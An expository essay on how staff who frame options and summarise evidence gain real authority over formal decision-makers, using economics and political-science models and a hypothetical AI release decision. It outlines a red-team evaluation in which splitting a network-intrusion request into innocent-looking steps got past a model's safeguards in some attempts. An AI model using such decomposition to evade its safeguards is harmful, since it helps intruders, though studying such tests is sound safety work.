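# Whether technical staff who frame options can steer the people who hold authority to decide

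## The right to decide and control over the decision

In most large organisations, the person with the right to make a decision did not gather the facts behind it. A minister signs regulations that officials drafted. The head of a drug agency approves a medicine when only her reviewers have read the trials. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have long asked how much control over such a decision lies with the person who signs it and how much with the people who prepared the papers. The question also arises at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), where safety staff test new models and write up the results, and executives and board members decide whether to release the models.

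In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a new AI model and plans to release it in two weeks. A safety team runs the evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The chief executive decides whether to release the model, and it stays unreleased unless she signs off. A board committee can reverse her decision. Neither she nor the committee can repeat the tests. They lack the training, and even with it they would need a month, as the safety team did.

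In the most important evaluation, the testers made 400 attempts to get the model to help break into a company's computer network, a request its safeguards should block. The model gave usable help in 12 attempts, or 3 per cent. Nine of the 12 used a single technique, splitting the request into innocent-looking steps. The team discovered this technique late and had time to try it only 30 times. It worked in 30 per cent of those attempts, while everything else the team tried worked in fewer than 1 per cent. The team's memo to the chief executive offers her two options: release on the planned date, or postpone for three months.

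### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) supplied the terms that most later work uses. Formal authority is the right to decide, including the right to reverse a subordinate's choice. Real authority is effective control over what the organisation decides, whoever holds that right. The chief executive has formal authority over the release, the committee has formal authority over her, and the safety team has none. Whether the team has real authority depends on what happens between the test and the signature, not on the company charter.

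Aghion and Tirole find a gap between the right to decide and control over the decision at every level of a firm. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by their divisions. The two economists explain this with a mathematical model in which a superior who knows little does better to approve a well-informed subordinate's proposal than to choose for herself, as long as their goals are not very different.

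They took the idea from Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy appeared in *Economy and Society* in 1921/22, after his death. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model as a hierarchy of disciplined, rule-bound professionals who hold their posts on merit. But Weber also thought that a political master, whether a king, a president or a parliament, faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts, and that officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge to themselves. On this reasoning, an absolute monarch is weaker than a constitutional one because he hears only from his officials, while a constitutional monarch can also learn something from public criticism of them.

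Weber observed that slave-owning societies depended on their slaves, yet the slaves held no power. Being indispensable to a ruler therefore does not necessarily give people power over him. The chief executive in the release case depends on both her safety team and the electricity company, but the team's position is different because it supplies almost everything she knows about the model's safeguards.

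In a 1951 passage that Aghion and Tirole quote, the American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon says that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss's choice determine what he does. The worker will do so only within a limited range of choices, which Simon called his "area of acceptance". If a chief executive ordered the safety team to delete its test records, for example, the order might fall outside that range. Simon was writing about people who take instructions, but people who give instructions can also accept the choices of those below them. If the chief executive lets the team's recommendation settle her choice whenever it falls within a range she can tolerate, the team has something close to Simon's authority over her, although she keeps the right to overrule the team and it has no such right over her.

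Weber and Simon paid little attention to the list of choices in these arguments. The political scientist Schattschneider (1957) addressed it in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, telling the American Political Science Association that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that a modern society contains far more potential conflicts than it can fight out. In his view, whoever decides which of them becomes the issue also decides who lines up against whom, and so allocates power before anyone votes.

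Schattschneider was writing about parties and elections, and his claim needs some care when applied to a company. Political rivals contest the definition of the issue and rarely agree on it. The chief executive reads one memo, with no rival memo beside it, so she is easier to lead than an electorate. But unlike a voter, she can send the memo back and ask for a third option. Control over the alternatives gives staff power over her only if she does not know what else was possible or has no time to ask.

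### How a test result shrinks on its way up

James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), described a process they called uncertainty absorption. People at one level of an organisation draw a conclusion from a body of evidence and send only the conclusion to the level above. That level treats the conclusion as a fact and builds on it, but cannot check it without the evidence.

The network evaluation shows how this works. The testers' log has 400 entries, each with the technique, the model's reply and the tester's judgement on whether that reply would be of any use to an intruder. Some of those judgements were close calls. The team condenses the log into a twenty-page report, which includes the 3 per cent figure, a paragraph on the step-by-step technique and a note that time ran out, but leaves out the close calls. The head of the team then reduces the report to one slide for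 the chief executive, with the line "Safeguards held in 97% of attempts", and leaves out the technique. Finally, the chief executive's office prepares a table for the board committee that lists a dozen evaluations with one word beside each, and marks this one "passed".

Nobody lied, and each summary is a defensible account of the document before it. But a committee member who reads "passed" cannot tell from that word that an intruder who knew the technique would succeed about three times in ten, or how uncertain that estimate is. It is based on only 30 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to about 50 per cent.

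The same log could have led to the opposite entry, "failed", in the committee's table. A head of team who wanted a delay might have written on the slide that testers had found a technique that defeats the safeguards in 30 per cent of attempts, which is just as true as the 97 per cent figure. Uncertainty absorption gives discretion to whoever writes the summary, whichever outcome that person prefers.

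Technical staff have to leave some information out of their reports, since a chief executive who read every test transcript would not need a safety team and would have no time to run the company. Leaving out how good the evidence is does the most damage. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, decision-makers who do not learn how strong the experts' evidence is have to guess, and a wrong guess counts as the experts' failure. Experts may have honest reasons for leaving this out, and some feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would convey more precision than they have.

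Staff therefore control what to test, what to report, which options to offer and how to present the material. In the release case, the team chose to test for network intrusion and stopped work on the new technique after 30 tries. It chose which findings went into the report. It offered two options, leaving out a release without the model's ability to run code and a two-day delay to test the technique properly. Its head chose to print 97 rather than 3 or 30. All of these choices can affect the chief executive's decision without changing her formal authority. Some are harder for her to notice than others. She may think of a missing option herself, but nothing in the papers will show that a test was never run unless someone on the team mentions it.

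### What counts as steering

Staff steer a decision, rather than just give good advice, when they cause it to differ from what the decision-maker would have chosen with all the staff's information and a free choice of options. The decision-maker is the person or body with formal authority. In the release case, that is the chief executive or, if the matter goes further, the committee.

The comparison takes the decision-maker's own aims as given. Suppose the chief executive would have released the model on schedule even after reading the whole log, because she believes that intruders already have better tools. A team that gets her to postpone by leaving out its evidence on those tools has steered her. The postponement may have been wise, but the definition concerns only who controlled the decision.

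The table sets out three versions of the case. In each, the chief executive would have released the model if she had received no advice.

| What she would choose if she knew all that the team knows | What she chooses after reading the memo | What the team has done |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone | Postpone | Informed her |
| Release | Postpone | Steered her towards delay |
| Postpone | Release | Steered her towards launch |

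When the team informs her, it completely changes her decision, but she remains in control because the team has corrected a mistake she would have wanted corrected. When it steers her towards launch, it appears to have done nothing, since she does what she would have done without the team. Her control therefore has to be judged against the choice she would make if fully informed. If it were judged against the choice she would make without advice, the honest team would look domineering and the team that withheld its findings would look harmless.

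The definition can apply even to tests that nobody ran. The staff have no results from them to share, but they know what they left untested, and a free choice of options includes the choice to order more testing. A chief executive who knew that the team had tried the step-by-step technique only 30 times could have asked for 300 tries. The team steered her if she would have asked but the memo kept her from seeing the need.

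The definition does not depend on motive either. The head of the team may have printed 97 per cent only because it was the overall figure. If the slide led the chief executive to approve a release that she would have stopped after seeing the full log, the head of the team still steered her. Steering in this sense is a wider category than manipulation, and probably more common. It is also hard to prove. In an invented case, we can stipulate what the chief executive would have done with the full log, but an investigator in a real company has to infer it.

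### Anticipation, and why approval rates mislead

Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, reviews research on government officials whose main work is to develop policy. These officials have real discretion, often over how to define a problem as well as how to solve it, but they use it knowing that a minister must eventually endorse the result. In a study by Page and Jenkins that Bach describes, middle-ranking British officials looked for clues to what a minister would accept in the general direction of government policy, their earlier dealings with the minister, the views of outside groups and the department's settled priorities. A superior can therefore shape a draft without commenting on it, a constraint political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy".

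Suppose that last year the chief executive in the release case refused every delay longer than a week. The safety team wants a three-month delay but expects another refusal, so it recommends release with a week of close monitoring, and she signs. An observer who sees only the recommendation and the signature might conclude that the team controls her decisions, even though it gave up the delay it wanted before making the recommendation.

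The political scientist Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, illustrated what he called the rule of anticipated reactions with a story about Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could name only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, on which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought such reversals were rare because the public did have influence. Officials deliberated almost daily about how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves, and because they guessed correctly, they seldom had to retreat.

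Friedrich's more serious example is the Foreign Office's hesitation before the First World War. Lord Grey, the minister in charge, put off making Britain's position clear because he believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight beside France and Russia. Parliament thus constrained him without voting anything down. Friedrich offered his rule as a hypothesis and supported it with anecdotes, so it doesn't show how often people anticipate reactions in this way. But it does show that a body that rarely reverses decisions may still have considerable control over them.

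Anticipation limits steering but doesn't rule it out, because a superior will usually approve some options she would not have chosen herself. If the chief executive would approve either a release with monitoring or a release to a hundred selected customers, a team that knows this can propose whichever it prefers. Bach describes a case study by Paquet in which officials worked on immigration policy under a broad mandate. Their political superiors had left the core problem essentially undefined, so the officials defined it. Pressure from above to align the text with the government's overall agenda later forced them to adjust the proposal, but its core survived.

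Staff can also guess wrong. If the chief executive has changed her mind about long delays since last year, the team's silence denies her an option she would now take. That is steering by the definition above, even though the team did not want the result either.

Suppose the company announces that its chief executive accepted 49 of the safety team's last 50 recommendations. She may have signed them unread, the team may have recommended only what it expected her to accept, or they may have wanted the same things. The approval rate is 98 per cent in every case, so one cannot tell from it who is in control. The drafts that the team abandoned would be better evidence, as would a change of chief executive. If someone with different views takes over and the same team changes its recommendations to suit her, while the approval rate stays at 98 per cent, then the team has been following its superiors.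 Research on government has a related weakness. Bach warns that some studies pick cases in which officials' ideas prevailed and do not specify the conditions under which officials fail to get their way.

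## When a subordinate's recommendation settles the matter

Aghion and Tirole look at what the superior knows when she signs, because approval rates can't show who is in control. A recommendation settles the matter only if she hasn't found out for herself what each option would do. How often that happens depends on how hard she and her staff each work to find out.

### The model

The superior, whom economists call the principal, has formal authority. Her subordinate, the agent, investigates and recommends. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be so bad for the principal, and at least one so bad for the agent, that neither wants to choose without information. In the release case, the chief executive is the principal and the safety team is the agent. The projects are different ways of releasing the AI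 system, such as to everyone, to a hundred selected customers, or without the ability to run code.

The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. His benefit may be better career prospects, new skills or less work. The numbers α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure congruence, which is how far one person's favourite also serves the other. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, so with α = 0.75 she gets three-quarters of what her own favourite would give her. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets βb on average. Doing nothing is worth zero to both.

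The principal and the agent each decide how much effort to put into investigating. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent's probability is e. The effort costs her g_P(E) and him g_A(e), and each further increase in the probability of learning costs more than the last.

With probability E, then, the principal is informed and chooses her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. With probability (1 − E)e, she knows nothing but he is informed. He recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice is worse. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows anything, and they do nothing. The payoffs are therefore:

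Principal's payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Agent's payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The agent has real authority when his recommendation settles the matter, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

The subordinate steers the decision only if his favourite project differs from his superior's. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one. The probability that he steers the decision is then (1 − E)e(1 − α).

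### What closer supervision costs

The agent's effort matters only when the principal is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. The marginal value to the agent of a higher chance of success is therefore (1 − E)b, and he increases his effort until its marginal cost equals that value. If b = 1 and effort e costs e²/2, the marginal cost is e, so he chooses e = 1 − E. The quadratic cost is a simplification. Aghion and Tirole assume that marginal cost rises without limit as the chance of success approaches 1, so nobody is ever certain to find the answer.

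| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | Chance that the agent is informed (e) | Agent's choice prevails | Principal's choice prevails | Nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 16% | 60% | 24% |

When the principal triples her chance of knowing the answer, the agent's real authority, measured by how often his choice prevails, falls from 64 to 16 per cent. It would have fallen only to 32 per cent if he had kept working as hard, but he puts less effort into finding an answer because he expects her to ignore his findings more often.

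Closer supervision restores some of the principal's control but gives staff less reason to investigate. Whether she gains overall depends on congruence. In this example, even if her own effort were no burden to her, she would do better at E = 0.6 than at E = 0.2 only if α were below about 0.83. Above that, she loses more from the agent's reduced effort than she gains from getting her own way.

The result depends on what staff want. The agent in the model investigates projects only to get his favourite one chosen. Testers who take pride in finding flaws, or who would lose their jobs if they missed one, have other reasons to investigate. Aghion and Tirole also assume that both sides prefer some project to none, but an AI system stays unreleased if nobody acts, which is what a safety team seeking a delay wants.

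### Overload, urgency and several superiors

A principal who supervises many agents has less time for each, so E falls. Each agent's real authority then rises, because she overrules him less often and he works harder when he expects less interference. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who chooses the number of her subordinates well will always be overloaded, meaning that the last subordinate she takes on would need more attention than he was worth if the others' effort stayed the same. She takes him on because the others work harder when she has less time to interfere.

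She could promise to leave them alone, but they would have no reason to believe her. Suppose that B = 1, α = 0.75 and the principal's effort reduces her payoff by E². With the agent from the earlier example, the two settle at E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, and her payoff is 0.64. Now suppose that investigating becomes easier for her, so that the same effort reduces her payoff by about 40 per cent less, or 7E²/12. They settle at E = 0.6 and e = 0.4, and her payoff falls to 0.51. She is worse off because she can't resist investigating more when it is easier, and the agent, knowing this, cuts his effort.

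Urgency also gives staff more influence. Suppose the principal can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, and the product will earn money only until a better one replaces it. Each week of checking costs her a week's earnings from the agent's project, or αB. It also gives her a chance of finding her own favourite, which would earn (1 − α)B more in every remaining week. If α is 0.5 and she has a one-in-ten chance of finding it each week, checking is worthwhile only while more than ten weeks remain. She will therefore investigate for up to ten weeks if 20 remain when the proposal arrives, but approve it at once if only eight remain.

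A subordinate may therefore gain by submitting his proposal late if the option he prefers would suit his superior badly. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility without modelling it formally, and they note that a late proposal could make her suspicious. In the release case, the memo reaches the chief executive two weeks before the planned date, and she would need a month to repeat the tests. She can't check the memo in time unless she postpones the release, regardless of who wrote it or whether they want a launch or a delay.

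Having several superiors can weaken supervision too. If five committee members share the benefit of a good decision equally, each gains only a fifth of what a sole superior would, and each may hope that someone else will read the report. If the burden of reading rises with the square of the amount read, the five together are less likely to be informed than a sole superior would be. The opposite can happen if everyone can easily read a little but no one can study the report thoroughly, because five people who each read a little may catch what one would miss.

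Committee members may also want different things. Staff can then play them off against each other, but if each member has a veto, staff may find it harder to get anything approved. The number of superiors therefore predicts staff influence less well than overload or urgency does.

### When the principal stops signing

An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal because she expects to gain from it. Suppose instead that she would gain 1 from his favourite project in four cases out of five and lose 6 in the fifth. She would lose 0.4 on average by accepting it, so she does nothing unless she has found a better project herself, and the agent loses his real authority however much he knows.

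An agent can recover some of his influence by showing the principal evidence that she can check. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a variant of their model in which one of the projects would harm the principal. She uses her formal authority to withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project, and then accepts whichever of the others he recommends.

A chief executive could treat either team this way. If she thinks the product team would launch anything, she can refuse to approve a release until she sees the network test log. If she thinks the safety team would ask for three months whatever it found, she can require it to show which tests need that long. In both cases, staff lose influence because she doubts that their aims are close to hers, even if she trusts their skill.

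### Why staff may tell a powerful superior less

Suppose the agent knows something useful before anyone investigates, such as which few projects deserve a look. If he tells the principal, her own investigation takes less effort, so she does more of it. He gets βb when she is informed, and b with probability e when she isn't, or eb on average. He therefore gains from telling her only if β is greater than e. In the example where he has an 80 per cent chance of finding the answer, he keeps quiet unless her favourite would give him more than 80 per cent of what his own would.

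An agent whom nobody can overrule doesn't have to worry that a superior will use what he tells her to overrule him. If he finds the answer, he does as he likes, and if he doesn't, he is glad of her help. So when their aims are far apart, a superior may learn less because she has the power to act on what she learns. When their aims are close, Aghion and Tirole find that her authority can instead encourage communication, since the subordinate is happy to let her choose.

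In the release case, a list of the techniques the safety team had no time to try would be information of this kind. The chief executive could give the list to outside testers and soon know as much as the team does. A team that trusts her judgement will hand it over, but a team that expects her to use the new results to justify a decision it opposes has a reason not to mention the list.

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply a similar point one level higher, to chief executives and their boards. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors her. The more she tells it, the better it can advise her, but also the better it can interfere with her plans. If she expects close monitoring, she may say little, and the board then does both jobs badly. Shareholders can therefore benefit from choosing a friendlier board than they otherwise would, because she will tell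 it more.

The argument depends on the chief executive being the board's main source of information and valuing the board's advice. A chief executive who expects to learn nothing from her directors has no reason to confide in them, however friendly they are.

### Delegation that rests on a reputation

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can permanently give her formal authority to the agent. He then works harder, because she can't overrule him, and she works less. The drawback for her is that he chooses the option he prefers whenever he is informed, even if she is informed too. Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to their subordinates, and to keep decisions they are already well informed about.

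Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a boss can give a subordinate the right to decide while he still works for her. She can always overturn his decision, so when she tells him a matter is his to decide, she is only promising not to use a right she still has. He will rely on the promise if she is known for keeping such promises. She has reason to keep it as long as the future work she would lose by breaking it is worth more to her than overruling him today.

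A boss who promises to follow her subordinates' recommendations can find the promise harder to keep when she knows more. If she knows only that their proposals pay off on average, she has little reason to stop any one of them. If she can see that a particular proposal will hurt her, she is tempted to make an exception, and her subordinates will remember it. A chief executive who promises to follow the safety team's recommendations has given the team real authority, but she is most likely to break the promise when a launch matters most to her.

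Like a reputation, the losses from reversing a decision can make a principal less likely to overrule a subordinate. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later, but only at a loss. She then lets small disagreements pass and intervenes only when a great deal is at stake. A board committee that can reverse a release only after customers have started using the product is in this position, which gives the people who launched it some freedom.

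### A laboratory test

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a card game, which they ran mainly with students in Zurich. In each of ten rounds, a computer paired a principal with an agent and showed them 36 cards. One card was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing.

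The principal decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the agent for that round. Both players then spent points on a chance of learning what every card was worth. The number of points rose with the square of the chance, up to 25 for certainty. The player without the right to choose then recommended a card, and the other player picked one.

Each player earned 40 points from his or her own favourite. The researchers varied what the principal earned from the agent's favourite and what the agent earned from the principal's, which made four versions of the game. To maximise her expected earnings, the principal should have kept the right to decide when she would earn 20 points from the agent's favourite, and given it away when she would earn 35.

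The players behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Principals who kept the right to decide chose their own favourite every time if they knew what the cards were worth, and followed the agent's recommendation in 94 per cent of cases if they didn't.

Principals were much less willing to give up the right to decide. In the two versions where they should have kept control, they delegated in 14 and 16 per cent of rounds. In the two where they should have delegated every time, they did so in only 36 and 43 per cent. Principals who delegated in those latter versions earned on average 30 and 45 per cent more than those who kept control. They may also have played differently in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove that keeping control was a mistake. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work. Given those expectations, 68 and 92 per cent of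 the decisions to keep control lowered the principal's expected earnings.

Practice helped only a little. In a longer game with larger gains from delegation, principals still gave up the right to decide in only about 57 per cent of the last 25 rounds. One reason seems to be that they disliked being overruled. A principal who had delegated, found her favourite card and then watched the agent choose his own was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who earned the same points without knowing what she had missed. The researchers suggest that principals keep control partly to avoid this regret.

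Subordinates put in less effort than the theory predicts. When principals kept the right to decide, subordinates' average chance of being informed was between 14 and 27 per cent in the four versions, while the theory predicted 25 to 35 per cent. Subordinates chose no effort in 29 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the version, although a 5 per cent chance of learning the answer cost only 0.06 points. The same subordinates chose chances of 59 to 68 per cent for rounds in which they would hold the right to decide. Principals who kept control worked harder than they needed to.

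A rough estimate, made by multiplying the average efforts, suggests that the agent's choice prevailed in 5 to 14 per cent of rounds where the principal kept control, compared with a predicted 11 to 19 per cent. Agents had less real authority than predicted because principals searched harder and many agents gave up.

But the agents responded only weakly to supervision itself. In theory, an agent who expects the principal's chance of being informed to be ten percentage points lower should raise his own by six points, but the agents raised theirs by only 1.6. Lacking the right to decide seems to have discouraged them more than expecting a well-informed principal did. A chief executive who stops reading reports to encourage her staff to show more initiative may therefore see a smaller increase than the theory predicts.

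Herz and Zihlmann (2023), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Power*, used the same game to test whether subordinates work less when they think their superior has a weak claim to decide. They compared a version in which the two players' payoffs were symmetrical with one in which the choice mattered more to the agent and both would gain if he made it. Agents without the right to decide had the same financial reason to work in both versions, but they put in about 7 per cent less effort in the unequal one. The drop was larger among those whose view of who ought to decide had shifted most. The effect is small, but it suggests that subordinates work less when their superior keeps a decision they think should be theirs.

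The game leaves out the main source of staff power in technical organisations, which is that staff can get information more easily than their superiors. Principals and agents needed the same number of points to get information, so a principal could always find out for herself if she was willing to use them. The chief executive in the release case can't do that in the time she has. The experiment is good evidence that people accept recommendations when they know nothing themselves, but it can't show how often real superiors are in that position.

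### A board's own experts

A board that depends on executives for its facts can hire technical experts of its own. In the model, this makes it easier for the board to investigate. The experts could rerun the step-by-step attack in the release case 300 times, or point out that the memo left out a two-day delay. Executives and staff would then find it harder to get approval for a plan that the board would reject if it knew more.

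A board that gathers its own information may lose some of what executives and staff used to tell it. According to *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), an aggressive board has strong incentives to gather its own information, while a friendly one communicates better with the chief executive. *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?* (Isaka, 2016) builds on Adams and Ferreira's model to compare a board that brings in private information with one that considers only what people inside the firm already know. As the title implies, shareholders don't always want the better-informed board.

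Directors who can't read the safety team's log can hire experts to read it, but they can't easily check the experts' account either, so the experts gain some real authority over the board. Hiring them helps the directors only if the experts' aims are closer to the board's than those of the executives and staff they check.

The effect of expert review on the safety team also depends on what the board asks its experts to do. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. Comparing the safety team's slide with its log is a similar kind of checking, and a team that expects it has more reason to report the 30 per cent figure. If an expert instead draws up a rival release plan, the expert is competing with the team to make the choice, and the team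 has less reason to look for a better plan itself.

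## Choosing which options reach the decision-maker

If the safety team alone draws up the release plans, it may be able to move the chief executive away from what she wants, even if she knows as much about every option as the team does. Research on referendums describes this kind of power over people who know what they want but can only say yes or no. It differs from the power in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the decision-maker follows a recommendation only when she is uninformed. The team loses its monopoly on the options when another expert draws up a rival plan.

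### A proposal nobody can amend

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. A school superintendent proposes a budget, which residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a default that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or nothing. The superintendent wants as much money as possible, so he proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the default. If a defeat would close the schools, parents will vote for a much larger budget than they want.

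The same reasoning applies to the release case. Suppose the possible decisions lie on a scale from 0, an unrestricted release, to 10, no release, with increasingly tight restrictions in between. The chief executive's ideal is 3 and the safety team's is 8. Each prefers whatever lies closer to their own ideal, and the chief executive knows exactly what every point on the scale involves. The team makes one proposal, which she must accept or reject.

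If the default is 0, it is three points from her ideal of 3. She will accept anything up to 6, which is equally far away, so the team proposes 6 and gets it. If the default is 10, nothing on the scale is worse for her, so the team proposes its own ideal, 8, and gets it. But if she is allowed to amend the proposal, she changes it to 3, whatever the default.

A product team that wanted a launch could exploit the same rules. The table adds such a team, whose ideal is 1, and shows the outcome when each team writes the only proposal.

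| Default | What she will accept | Result if the safety team proposes | Result if the product team proposes | Result if she may amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

Which team writes the memo makes a seven-point difference when the default is no release, but no difference when the default is what the decision-maker would have chosen anyway or when she may amend. The default and the right to amend therefore matter more than the drafting, because they determine how much influence the drafting can have.

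Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that a highway department can win approval for a more expensive replacement bridge if the old one is in bad shape, although the old bridge's condition has nothing to do with the best size for the new one. They also concluded that most residents may be better off if officials can levy some taxes without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten to leave them without services.

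Romer and Rosenthal applied the same point to "zero-base" budgeting, a reform the US Congress was then considering. It would have required agencies to justify the whole budget of each federal programme every few years, starting from zero. Its supporters wanted to eliminate waste. Romer and Rosenthal thought it could instead help agencies whose work Congress would never allow to stop, because Congress would have to choose between the agency's figure and zero. A rule that no AI model can be released without a signature has a similar weakness. If the people who want a launch write the only proposal, they get their ideal outcome, according to the table, even though the rule looks strict towards them.

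### Who sets the default

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the default and the voters can't change it, but a chief executive can usually set the default herself. She might announce that, unless she decides otherwise, the company's model will go to selected customers on a certain date, with restrictions that put the release at 3. The team can still change her mind with new evidence, but it gains nothing from being the only one to write proposals. She can usually decide whether to allow amendments too, since nobody in the company can stop her from sending a memo back.

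An announced date can also work against her. Suppose the company still needs her signature, and the default is a postponement that she dislikes as much as a release at 5. She would normally accept nothing tighter than 5. But if missing the date would embarrass the company, and she dislikes the embarrassment as much as another two points on the scale, she will accept a release as tight as 7. Her choice of date therefore strengthens whoever holds the only plan that can be ready in time.

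The right to amend a proposal helps the decision-maker only if she knows what else is possible and has time to get it. If the memo arrives two weeks before the model's launch and engineers need three weeks to remove its ability to run code, she can only accept or reject the proposal, like a voter in a referendum.

The team's threat must also be believable. If she expects the team to return the next morning with 6, she has good reason to turn down 8. Romer and Rosenthal avoid this problem by assuming a single vote. In a company, a proposer has this kind of power mainly when there is no time for another round.

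In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980), laboratory committees chose under simple majority rule and under a closed rule, which restricts amendments. Under both rules, their choices came fairly close to the core, the set of options that no group with the power to replace them would want to replace. Restricting amendments leaves fewer groups with that power, so a proposal can survive even if most members would have liked to change it.

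### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal noticed that Oregon's school districts provided a test. Each district could raise a certain sum every year without a vote, but needed a referendum to raise more. The sum was based on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. Districts that had spent a lot in 1916 therefore had a comfortable default budget in the 1970s, while many others had a default of zero or close to it. If voters simply got the budget that the middle voter wanted, these differences shouldn't have affected spending.

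*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that estimates which include the default budget, the one that applies if voters reject the proposal, explain school spending significantly better than the standard model based on the middle voter. Superintendents had the most leverage where the default was too low to keep the schools open. The threat of closure was real, since a few districts did close their schools for several months after voters rejected the budget.

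But the superintendents were less skilful than the model assumes. A superintendent who knew the voters perfectly would propose the largest budget they would accept and win narrowly. Only 69 of 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971 passed a budget at the first attempt, while 25 needed two attempts, 13 needed three and 4 needed four. Some defeats may have been deliberate, since a superintendent allowed several votes can start high and come down. Ladha and colleagues also found signs that superintendents misjudged turnout or what voters wanted, and no sign that they learned from a defeat.

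Many voters seem not to have known how much state aid their district received, so they thought the default was lower than it was. The superintendents therefore gained from the voters' ignorance as well as from the rules.

Districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways that still affected spending in 1971, so a change of default within the same districts is better evidence. Oregon changed the default in 1987, when it introduced a "safety net" that guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation, if voters rejected the budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared budgets before and after the change and found that it sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

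Officials who have this power may not use it fully. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 school districts in New York State that had to put their budgets to a vote. Large districts behaved more like the superintendent in the model, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. The researchers had guessed that ambitious officials are more common in large districts, but acknowledge that size may also reflect differences among the voters.

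Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Oregon's referendums had most of that structure, including a default fixed by law and a ballot that nobody could amend. Few companies have either, so the Oregon results show what a proposer can do under strict rules, but not how often staff have such rules.

### When the order of votes decides

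Staff need to win over only a majority of a board committee. Whose vote they need can depend on the default. In Romer and Rosenthal's three-voter bridge example, the deciding vote passes from one voter to another as the old bridge gets better. If the committee considers more than two options, their order can matter too.

Suppose three members must choose between an unrestricted release, a release to a hundred customers and a postponement. They rank the options as follows.

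| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Unrestricted | Hundred customers | Postpone |
| Ben | Hundred customers | Postpone | Unrestricted |
| Carla | Postpone | Unrestricted | Hundred customers |

Carla puts the hundred-customer release last because she thinks it brings most of the risk and little of the income. The committee votes on two options, then chooses between the winner and the third.

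Whoever sets the order of these votes can choose the outcome, because the option that enters last wins every time. If the first vote is between the two kinds of release, the unrestricted one wins with the votes of Ann and Carla, then loses to postponement. If the first vote is between the hundred-customer release and postponement, the hundred-customer release wins with the votes of Ann and Ben, then loses to the unrestricted release. If the first vote is between postponement and the unrestricted release, postponement wins, then loses to the hundred-customer release.

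This works only because the majority preferences form a cycle. If all three members had an ideal point on the scale from 0 to 10 and preferred whatever lay closer to it, the middle member's ideal would beat any other option, whatever the order of votes. The members must also vote without looking ahead. If the first vote is between the two kinds of release, Ann can see that her favourite would then lose to postponement, her last choice. If she votes for the hundred-customer release instead, it wins both rounds, and she gets her second choice.

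Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. To get the fleet they preferred, they designed an agenda that split the decision into a series of votes, and the club chose that fleet. One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so they then studied laboratory committees, where they could set the members' preferences through payments and change the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that control of the agenda alone can apparently control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but said that nobody yet knew how wide the range was.

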